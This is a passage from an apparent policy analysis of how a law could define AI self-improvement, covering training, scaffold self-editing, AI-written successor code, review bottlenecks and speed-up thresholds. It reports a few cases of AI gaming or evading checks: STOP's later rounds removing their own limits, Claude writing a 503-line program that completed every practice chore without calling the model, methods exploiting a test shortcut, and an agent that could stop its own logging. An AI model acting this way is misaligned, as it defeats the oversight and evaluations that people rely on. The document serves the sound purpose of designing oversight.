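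The amount of data is tiny. Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 number lists. Even at 100 tokens a list, that is a million tokens, or one ten-millionth of a 10-trillion-token training set. The lists had this effect because the student was learning from nothing else at the time, and the same lists would probably have had very little effect if scattered through pretraining. But developers do train on small, specialised datasets in the last stages of training, where a quota based on total tokens would restrict them least.

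*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly for bad traits. This seems more useful than a quota. An inspector would need a record of each dataset's source, which a developer can keep, but would not need to find the trait in the data.

### Memory outside the weights

Both definitions cover only improvements made by changing a model's weights. An agent can also improve by taking notes. Suppose it spends an afternoon learning how a company's accounting software works and saves what it learns to a file. The next morning, its scaffold loads the file before the agent starts work. The agent is now better at the job, but its weights haven't changed and nobody has trained it, so neither definition applies.

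SEAL's main experiment shows how close the two routes can be. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could already understand when given the text. They used considerable computing power to put that information into the weights, which raised the score to 47%. A scaffold that saved each passage and gave it back to the model would probably have done better, without changing the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that improves the scaffold.

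Notes are limited because a model can read only so much at once, and a written tip may not give it a skill that takes long practice. For now, large general gains in ability come mostly from training. But a rule about weights would give developers a reason to put more of an agent's learning into files, which the rule would not cover.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether LoRA adapters count as weights. An adapter is stored in a separate file that software can load or remove like a page of notes, but it changes the model's calculations directly. SEAL used adapters for its updates, so a definition that mentioned only "the weights" would leave room for dispute about whether SEAL had changed them.

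### The case for a training-based line

Training still has advantages for a regulator that few other parts of AI development share. A run has a beginning and an end, and it routinely produces records because engineers need them when something goes wrong. The largest runs also need so much computing power that few organisations can afford them, and some laws already use computing power to decide which developers they cover.

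*K2-Horizon* shows how much of training an inspector could see. The team published 58 training runs, 380 saved versions of its models, the pretraining data and the code, so anyone can follow a model through each stage and see what data it learned from. The logs for the largest model show that the team went back to an earlier saved version 40 times during pretraining, usually after a sudden jump in the error rate. In the first phase, 69% of those jumps happened on stretches of training that the team later discarded, so an inspector who saw only the finished model's history would have missed most of them.

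Few frontier developers would publish all this, but a law could require them to keep the same records and show them to an inspector in confidence. The inspector could use the records to settle questions that neither draft definition handles well, such as which model wrote the reasoning data, what graded it, and who decided to put the new version into use. The law would not need to define self-improvement for this purpose, because it could cover every large training run and let the inspector judge the risk.

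Cost is a weaker safeguard than it was. Pretraining remains expensive, but the stages in which models learn from their own attempts can be short. Reinforcement learning for the largest K2-Horizon model took 4.7 days, and the team merged its five specialist versions in a few minutes without any training. The edit Fan and colleagues reported needed one GPU for a few hours. A rule that applied only to large training runs would not cover the merger or the edit.

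An inspector could still detect them. A regulator could require a developer to register a digital fingerprint of the weights it had tested for safety. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. If the fingerprint of the model in use did not match, somebody or something had altered the model since the tests. This check comes closer to a bright line than either draft definition, although it would require access to the developer's servers. It would also raise some false alarms, because developers routinely release compressed versions of the same model. The K2-Horizon team published 23 of them, and each would need its own fingerprint.

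## Could the line be drawn at the software around a model?

An agent can get better at its work without any change to its model's weights, by rewriting the software around the model. A legislature could try to cover this by defining self-improvement to include "a system that makes lasting edits to its own prompts, tools, memory or control code". This is close to the old idea of a program rewriting itself, and an inspector could read the edits. But the definition would also cover an assistant that saves a note about its user's diet to memory.

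### How agents rewrite their own scaffolds

A scaffold can make a large difference because a model can only use its abilities through the tools it has. If its only way to fix a typo is to rewrite the whole file, it may well introduce new errors, however well it understands the code. A tool that replaces a single line removes that problem without making the model smarter.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of scaffold self-editing. The researchers wrote a short program that asks a language model for several improvements to a piece of code and keeps the best one, then ran the program on its own code. With GPT-4, the program improved over the first few rounds. One improved version beat the original on five kinds of problem that had not been used to improve it, scoring 75.1% on a type of logic puzzle where the original scored 21.2%.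 With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the program got worse. The researchers wrote that this was "not full recursive self-improvement", since the language model itself did not change. Even so, when they put limits on running time and model calls into the program's own prompt, later rounds removed those limits.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a complete coding agent. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but this system tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

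1. Software picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test, starting with 10 tasks and moving on to more if it passes.
5. Software adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

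The choice of parent depends on an agent's score *a* and the number *n* of working agents it has already produced. Its weight in the draw is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so weak agents are still picked occasionally. This was useful because the best agent in the main experiment descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents.

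After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A human engineer might have made many of the same changes. The agents learned to view and edit parts of a file, to try again if a fix came out empty, and to write several fixes and have a model choose the best.

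Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

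Removing the archive reduced the improvement most, but the fourth row matters more for the draft definition. When the starting agent made all the changes, the system still improved by 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full version. In this setup, a fixed agent edits other agents, so it arguably does not edit "its own" code. A developer could use this design to avoid the definition and keep most of the improvement.

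Some newer systems do not use the coding test. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, which makes separate changes to several copies of the same agent, reads the resulting programs, and combines the compatible changes into one new agent. It checks only that the new agent works as a program. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% from the same starting point but took 8.8 times as long. If a legislature narrowed its definition to systems that measure their own improvement, the definition would not cover ELITE.

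### How much of the improvement is real

A higher score does not always mean a better agent. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 25 combinations of model, test and method for improving scaffolds, which many researchers call harnesses. In the 21 cases with a clear gain, an average of 54% of the gain came from tricks that exploited a particular test, and 14% from using more computing power per task. The remaining third or so is an upper limit on the real improvement, because the researchers may have missed some tricks.

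Some of the tricks were blatant. In a test that asks a model to do household chores in a simulated home, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the scaffold for a very small model and produced a 503-line program that completed every practice chore without calling the small model. In a multiple-choice maths test, the same vaguely worded option was correct in 21 of the 35 practice questions, and all three methods that Ding and colleagues studied learned to pick it.

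Only three of the 25 cases involved a model editing its own scaffold, which is the situation the draft definition describes. The model was Claude Opus 4.8 each time. Its maths score rose by 48.6 percentage points, but Ding and colleagues attributed the whole gain to the shortcut. Three-quarters of its gain on a creativity test came from extra computing, and its SWE-bench score did not improve. Three cases are too few to settle much, but they are a reason not to treat every rising score as a sign of danger.

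*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares editing a model's scaffold with giving the model more attempts. On a set of command-line tasks, three models scored 67.6% on average. When each model made five attempts and the task's own tests were used to pick a successful one, the average rose to 82.0%. With a similar budget, editing the scaffold raised it to only 69.7%, or 79.0% if success on any of five attempts counted. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, scaffold editing beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80%. Scaffold editing may help most when a model has to adapt to something new and gets detailed feedback along the way.

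### Does the improvement carry over and compound?

Some scaffold improvements carry over to other models. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their SWE-bench run and replaced its model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the tasks with the improved scaffold and 19.0% with the original. The gain was much smaller on Polyglot, where a scaffold developed for o3-mini raised the same model's score from 35.6% to 36.8%. Scaffolds also transferred unevenly between tests. The one developed on SWE-bench doubled the Polyglot score, from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

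The ability to improve scaffolds may carry over to new kinds of work better than the improved scaffolds do. *VERSE* (2026) reports that scaffolds developed on Python tasks also helped with four other programming languages, but that a scaffold for one kind of work stayed specific to it. The software that had learned to improve scaffolds did carry over to a different kind of work.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested this more directly with agents that can rewrite the procedure they use to propose changes. The agents first practised on reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. The researchers then used the resulting procedures on a new task, building agents to grade olympiad maths solutions. After 50 rounds, these agents had a median accuracy of 63%, while agents built with the original procedure scored zero. The gap overstates the improvement, because the starting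 agent scored zero mainly for giving its answers in the wrong format. But the practised procedures had also gained useful techniques, such as keeping notes on which changes had worked.

These loops can be closed, but nobody has shown that they compound for long. After 200 rounds of self-improvement in the *Hyperagents* system, agents with earlier practice reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that chance could explain. *Hyperagents* states that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

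There is also a theoretical reason to expect them to level off. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, assume that each frozen model has a maximum quality it can reach, whatever the scaffold. If that maximum is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and an agent starts at 0.2, its future gains can total at most 0.4, so they must eventually shrink towards zero.

This is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows how high the limit is for a given model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that progress towards it need not be steady. For example, an agent might write a tool that lets it check its work in a new way, and suddenly solve problems it could not solve before. They propose testing this with a fixed model and increasingly capable scaffolds, but have not run the experiment. They found that in 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, the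 amount of code changed usually fell as a session went on. The same pattern appeared among programmers before AI tools existed, so the frozen model may not be the cause.

The limit also rises whenever someone swaps in a better model, as the result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows. *CoTrace* (2026) alternates between editing the scaffold and updating the model, so the model is no longer frozen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite their own training scripts. An agent that did so would be building new models, which is a much better reason for a law to apply than an agent improving its text editor.

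### Notes, instruction files and prompts

The draft definition covers an assistant that records in its memory that its user is vegetarian, because the assistant has edited itself and kept the edit. For the same reason, it covers a coding agent that works out how to run a project's tests and writes the command into its instruction file. It does not cover a user rewriting the assistant's standing prompt by hand, because the system made no edit. If she instead asks the assistant to improve that prompt and clicks "save", the definition probably does apply, even if the new prompt is identical to the one she would have written.

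*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts a change as self-evolution only if it persistently alters how the agent solves later tasks. This sensibly excludes an agent that edits only a customer's program. But the note about the vegetarian also meets the test, because it affects every recipe the assistant suggests from then on.

The requirement to "keep" edits, by contrast, can make the definition too narrow. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while working. If an agent like this deleted its new tools at the end of each task, the definition might not apply, however much the tools had helped. That could exclude even a long research project, since the whole project could count as a single task.

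If lawmakers narrowed the definition to tools and control code, they could miss some improvements, because an agent can often store the same improvement in its prompts or memory instead. Of the three methods that found the shortcut in the maths test, a rule about code would have covered only the one that recorded it as program code. Another recorded it in a file of written advice, and the third recorded it as an instruction in the prompt.

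Requiring a minimum gain in performance would exclude the dietary note, but someone would have to choose the test used to measure it. The 503-line program raised the score on the household chores from 0% to 100% without making the underlying model more capable, so a rule based on that score would have counted the program as an enormous advance.

A rule that covered only training would avoid all these false alarms, but it would also miss the Darwin Gödel Machine, ELITE and the *Hyperagents* experiments. The fingerprint check on a model's weights would find no change either, because the file would be identical before and after the agent more than doubled its score.

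### What an inspector could see

Scaffolds are easier to inspect than weights. Programmers already use version control, which records each change to a file and who made it. *StarHarness* (2026), which adapts scaffolds to a company's own systems, notes that people can test and reverse the edits like ordinary code changes. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the software also logs the edits it rejects. For *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues published logs of the prompts, tool calls, code changes and test results.

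An inspector with such records could trace an agent's ancestry and read what changed at each step. This is practical for a research run that produces 80 agents, but it would be unworkable for a consumer product in which millions of assistants each keep their own notes, many of them containing private information. An agent that controls its own logging could also stop it, much as the STOP program removed its limits, so a sensible rule would require the records to be kept where the agent cannot edit them. The Darwin Gödel Machine already works this way, since its agents cannot change the software that maintains the archive.

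Companies could also use these records to decide when to test again. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, frontier developers' safety policies already call for tests with good scaffolds, but mostly schedule new assessments around training. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between two assessments, the result may go unexamined. A duty to retest after major scaffold changes would address this, although someone would still have to decide which changes are major.

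### When a customer runs the loop

All of this works only if the regulator knows whom to inspect. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a customer can build and edit a scaffold around it without telling the developer. In most of the experiments by Ding and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude edited the scaffold of a Qwen model, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released with open weights. The people running the loop worked at Amazon and New York University. It isn't obvious which of these organisations, if any, the draft definition would regulate, because Claude was editing another model's scaffold and neither Anthropic nor Alibaba had decided to run the loop.

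Making the original developer responsible would be difficult. Alibaba cannot see what happens to a Qwen model on someone else's computers. Anthropic might notice the requests to Claude, but a customer could use an open-weight model for the editing instead. A developer can test its model before release with the best scaffold available, but a customer may later find a better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score with the simple starting scaffold was less than a third of its score with the improved one.

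Making the customer responsible would extend regulation to a very large number of ordinary businesses. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes agents that rewrite scaffolds so that small, cheap models can do office work such as approving budgets. A firm that used such agents to cut its accounting costs could be running a regulated self-improving system. Loops like this can be inexpensive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, testing one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5, compared with $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks.

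It would probably be more practical to limit any scaffold rule to the agents that frontier developers use for AI research. The rule would then not cover the loops that customers run. That gap seems tolerable while those loops mostly produce modest gains and tricks that only work on a particular test. It could become more serious, because customers who have downloaded a model's weights can change the weights as well as the software around them.

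## Could the line be drawn at AI writing its successor's code?

An agent that writes training code can help produce a more capable model, which may then write better training code. This is closer to the feedback loop that Good described than an agent that improves its own tools but leaves the underlying model unchanged. A legislature could target this loop by regulating "AI agents that write, test and merge code used to build a later model without human review", where merging a change means adding it to the codebase that a company's engineers share.

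Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use AI to write much of their code, so the definition's scope would depend heavily on what counts as "its successor's code."

### How much code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports this figure and also that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the three months to September as in 2024. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also does not state how much of Claude's code is used without a person changing it.

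In its essay on AI building itself, Anthropic had given lower figures. Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May, and the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. A difference in counting may explain part of the jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter. The earlier figure describes a typical engineer, while the later one is an average, which a few people running many agents could pull up. Anthropic called even the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

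The share written by AI also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code, when the company's count of merged code was just over 80%. A law with an 85% threshold might have applied to the company under one count but not the other. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier 90% claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly because the figure depends on what is counted.

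The other two developers report something similar. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April that OpenAI's models wrote or co-wrote about as large a share of its code as Claude did at Anthropic, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved".

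### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a clear case of a model speeding up the training of later ones. It searches for better programs in a loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the part that may change, and writes an automatic test that scores any version of it.
2. Software picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
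3. Gemini models propose changes to the code.
4. The test scores each new version, and the software stores the promising ones for use in later prompts.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a similar archive, but its agents edit agents. AlphaEvolve can work on any program that a computer can score.

One such program helps to train Gemini. Training is mostly multiplying huge tables of numbers, which software cuts into tiles small enough for a chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the tables. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing the size, and the test measured how fast the multiplication ran. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, the new rule made these calculations 23% faster on average than the rule its experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The calculations therefore probably took up only about 5% of training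 time.

Cutting training time by 1% saves one day on a 100-day run. That is useful, and it applies to every later run that uses the same code, but it is far from an intelligence explosion. The bigger change may have been in labour, since the paper reports that days of automated experiments replaced months of engineering.

AlphaEvolve might still fall outside the draft definition. In another project, it sped up the code for attention, a central step in models like Gemini, by 32.5%, and the paper reports that human experts confirmed the final version was correct. Leaving this case outside the definition seems reasonable, because a person can read a short program with one measurable purpose.

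*Agentic AI News* reports that Google has also used AlphaEvolve in its data centres, chip design and genomics research. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes a newer tool, built partly on AlphaEvolve, that generates and scores thousands of candidate programs for scientists. At that scale, a person can still feasibly read the winning program but not all the candidates.

### Agents that run the experiments

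With AlphaEvolve, a person chose the problem and wrote the test. Some newer agents make more of the decisions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that agents at the company now control part of its computing budget, decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, and run them. The company has not disclosed how much of the budget the agents control, but it keeps their reasoning visible to people.

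Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, described this arrangement and said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The two statements are compatible if the second refers to AI helping scientists design, train and debug the next model, which is how the article explains the term.

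Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Some AI research and development is closer to maintenance than to science. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

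AI agents are better at some research tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They scored 79% on checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

AI agents do worse when they have to come up with the idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. This early result covers a single technique, but it suggests that AI can write most of the code and still be some way from doing most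 of the research.

The draft definition could also miss some of the most important work, because an agent can shape its successor without writing code. Suppose an agent uses software that people wrote to try 40 mixtures of training data, then picks the best. The definition would not apply unless a list of percentages in a settings file counts as code. Yet the choice of mixture could affect the next model far more than a thousand bug fixes.

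### Whose successor?

The draft rightly refers to "a later model" and avoids the word "self". The Gemini models that proposed the tiling rule gained nothing from it, because the benefit went to models that Google trained afterwards. If a statute required a system to improve *itself*, Google could argue that these were separate systems, and a court might well agree. One bill in Congress also refers to "subsequent AI models", according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

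But "a later model" is too broad, because a later model isn't necessarily a better one. A company might use its best model to write the training code for a smaller, weaker one that runs on phones. The definition would cover that work, even though the concern is about a loop in which each model is more capable than the last.

The phrase "code used to build" a model is also very broad. Suppose an agent at a weather-forecasting firm fixes a fault in PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use for training. If a frontier company trains its next model with the corrected library, the agent has written code used to build that model, even though neither company planned it. The same problem arises within Anthropic, whose researchers use the coding agent it sells, Claude Code, in their own work. Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs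 a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), so a new colour scheme for Claude Code could count as AI-written code used to build the next Claude.

Lawmakers could limit the definition to code written for the purpose of building a model. That would exclude the weather firm, but it would repeat the weakness of the purpose-based exemptions in the pathogen rules, since developers could describe the same change as product maintenance. It might be better to name the components that matter most: the training program, the graders used in reinforcement learning, the software that selects training data, and the safety tests. An inspector could check whether a file belonged to one of these. The list would become outdated, as the list of 15 pathogens did, and developers could move code from one component to another, so someone would have to keep updating it.

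The AI that writes the code may also come from another company. A start-up could have Claude write the training code for the start-up's own model, which would not be Claude's successor. Anthropic's Claude Ship makes such arrangements easier. Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that the service, in a test release since November 2026, uses agents to review customers' code changes, fix problems and approve the changes. An AI developer could have an OpenAI agent write a change to a training program and Claude approve it. The change could then take effect without anyone reading it, even though neither system had improved itself.

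If the law applied only when a company's own AI wrote the code, developers could avoid it by using a rival's. It would be simpler to place the duty on the company that trains the new model, whichever AI wrote the code. That company controls its codebase and decides what to merge, while an AI supplier such as Anthropic may not know what its customers are building.

Even then, authorship is hard to record perfectly. Version control shows which account submitted a change, but an engineer can paste in an agent's code and submit it under her own name. Anthropic acknowledges that its system for attributing code to Claude has gaps, and some of the unattributed code came from other automatic tools. When AI writes 90% of the code, a regulator could reasonably presume that AI wrote any given change unless the developer showed otherwise.

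### How approval becomes nominal

Google's 88% measures steering, so it can't be read as the share of changes that people reviewed. An engineer can spend an afternoon telling an agent what to do and then merge the result without reading it, or leave the agent alone and read every line afterwards. The figure therefore does not show how much of Google's code the draft definition would cover.

Reviewing code has become harder because there is much more of it. Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck in its work. Its *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automated test jobs the company ran rose 25-fold in six months, and that engineers patched its test-selection software three times before finding a lasting solution.

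To see how this can affect approval, suppose that in 2024 an engineer wrote 100 lines of code a day and a colleague spent 30 minutes checking them, or 18 seconds a line. The colleague has at most four hours a day for review. The table applies the two multiples Anthropic has published.

| Code per engineer | Lines a day | Time needed at 18 seconds a line | Time available per line in four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
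| 2024 level | 100 | 30 minutes | 144 seconds |
| 8 times as much | 800 | 4 hours | 18 seconds |
| 45 times as much | 4,500 | 22.5 hours | 3.2 seconds |

At 8 times the 2024 level, the colleague can just keep up if she spends half of every working day on review. At 45 times the 2024 level, she can use that time either to glance at each line for about three seconds or to read 800 lines properly and approve the other 3,700 unread. In both cases, the company would record that a person approved every change.

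The starting figures are invented, and a reviewer can safely skim some changes. But anyone who spent more than 11 minutes a day reviewing a colleague's code in 2024 would need over eight hours a day to review 45 times as much code at the same pace.

Companies are trying to solve this by having people review less. The Claude Code team aims to cut human review time as far as it can without increasing incidents or "reverts" (changes that someone has to undo), according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes several layers of automated checks and AI review, with human approval that depends on the risk. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a person who approved it in the morning could hardly have followed them all.

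This approach makes sense for an app, where a bad change usually causes a visible fault and engineers can reverse it. It is less reassuring for training code, where a flaw in a grader might teach a model to hide its mistakes, and nobody might notice until months after the run. There would be no incident and nothing to revert, so by the team's measure, less human review would appear to have done no harm.

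Anthropic ran its AI reviewer over past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so a law that made developers replace AI review with human review could make the code worse. But the AI reviewer would still have missed most of the bugs, and a model that reviews its own work may overlook the same errors it overlooked when it wrote the code.

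### Three tests for human review

A law could require a named person to approve every change. This would take little effort, and an inspector could check it in seconds. It would also give that person a reason to be careful, as does the Claude Code team's rule, "You land it, you own it". But the arithmetic above shows that a named approval can mean little. The law would also have to deal with standing instructions. Claude Ship approves changes under policies that the customer's team sets, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026). If a manager tells it to approve whatever passes the tests, she has approved a policy and may never see the changes.

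A minimum review time, such as ten seconds a line, would directly address rushed approvals, but reviewers could easily evade it by leaving a file open without reading it. It would also direct attention to the wrong places. The rule would require hours of review when renaming a variable alters thousands of lines without changing what the program does. It would require only ten seconds for swapping a plus sign for a minus in a grader, which could train a model to do the opposite of what its developers want.

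The third option is to require a person to approve each training run. There are far fewer large runs than code changes, and a large run is so expensive that a company already has to decide whether to start it. OpenAI wrote in September that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, so the rule would mostly make existing practice mandatory. That person could also refuse or delay a run, which is difficult for a reviewer with thousands of code changes to check.

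But one signature would cover everything agents had changed since the previous run, and the signer could not have read it all. The rule would also need a minimum run size, because the agents at Google DeepMind run their own experiments and requiring a signature for each one would recreate the bottleneck. Agents could then make many discoveries in runs below that size and combine them in one large run.

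Random checks would help show when a developer's reviews have become careless, but they are poor at catching rare sabotage. Suppose a run depends on 10,000 changes and an inspector reads 300 of them at random. If 1% of the changes are faulty and she recognises every fault she reads, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if an agent has hidden a single harmful change, she has only a 3% chance of reading it.

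Sign-off on large runs looks like the most workable of the three tests, provided the signer has to know what is being approved. A law could require a record of what changed since the last run and the name of a person who had read certain parts of the code in full. Sensible choices would be the graders, the safety tests and the software that logs agents' actions, because a flaw in these could shape a successor's behaviour or hide it. They are probably a small fraction of the codebase, so a person could still read them carefully.

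### The whole industry, or the loop people fear?

One clear advantage of this line over those based on training or scaffolds is that it describes the process people are worried about. Anthropic's prospectus uses "closing the loop" to mean a cycle in which each version of Claude helps build the next. It lists Claude's part in running experiments, preparing training data, carrying out safety audits, and writing and reviewing code. The other draft definitions would miss much of this. For example, AlphaEvolve's tiling rule changed neither a model's weights nor an agent's scaffold.

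The line also suits inspection fairly well, because an inspector would only have to establish who had written certain files and who had read them, not how intelligent a system was.

The main objection is that this definition covers how the whole industry now works, including routine repairs. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. If any of that code also supported research, a strict review rule could have delayed the repairs for little gain in safety.

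Weakening the rule creates the opposite problem. If any signature counts as human review, every developer can escape the definition by assigning someone to click "approve". Developers would have a strong incentive to do so if the definition triggered a ban or a large fine. A vague phrase does less harm in a reporting requirement. The Whitesides bill, for example, would let federal evaluators ask developers to estimate how much AI development work they complete "without human review" and to explain their methods.

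The amount of unreviewed code also doesn't measure how dangerous the work is. Agents could write an entire training program without improving the next model, and a single unreviewed change to a grader could make that model considerably worse.

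## Can the speed-up of AI research be measured?

A legislature could base its rule on results rather than on who wrote or approved the code. The rule would apply once AI had sped up AI research by a set amount, whatever mixture of training, scaffolds and code produced the gain. This approach is risk-based and would not cover routine bug fixes, but someone would have to measure the speed-up and decide what to compare it with.

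### Thresholds the companies have set themselves

Frontier developers have written such levels into their voluntary safety policies, and reaching one generally commits the company to stronger safeguards. The table's wording for Anthropic's July 2026 policy follows *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

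| Policy | What reaches the level | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 |
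| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025), upper level | Two years of progress in one year | Average rate from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because AI is automating research | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), acceleration | Use of a model makes AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
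| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The human team |

If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, that would be enough under Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's upper level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, although the company might have passed the lower level long before. Under Google's wording, Google decides whether a doubling is "substantial".

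Anthropic's change of baseline probably makes the threshold higher in the 2026 policy than in the 2025 one, because a top speed can't be lower than the average over the same period. The new baseline also requires someone to decide when AI began to contribute much, and people within one company could disagree on that date by a year or more.

### Asking the people who do the work

The easiest way to measure a speed-up is to ask researchers. Anthropic surveyed its staff for its February 2026 risk report, in which it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of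 it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the public record suggested that the model could not automate research in any key field. So Anthropic had probably reached the right answer on poor evidence. A regulator who read only the company's report could not have known that. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

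A controlled experiment comparing similar researchers with and without AI help would be better than a survey, but METR (2026) explains in a July research note that such a study is very difficult to run accurately. The note cites self-reported gains of around 4 times from Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model and around 2 times from a METR survey. Anthropic and METR both urge great caution about these figures. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a gain of about 12 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this figure came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji.

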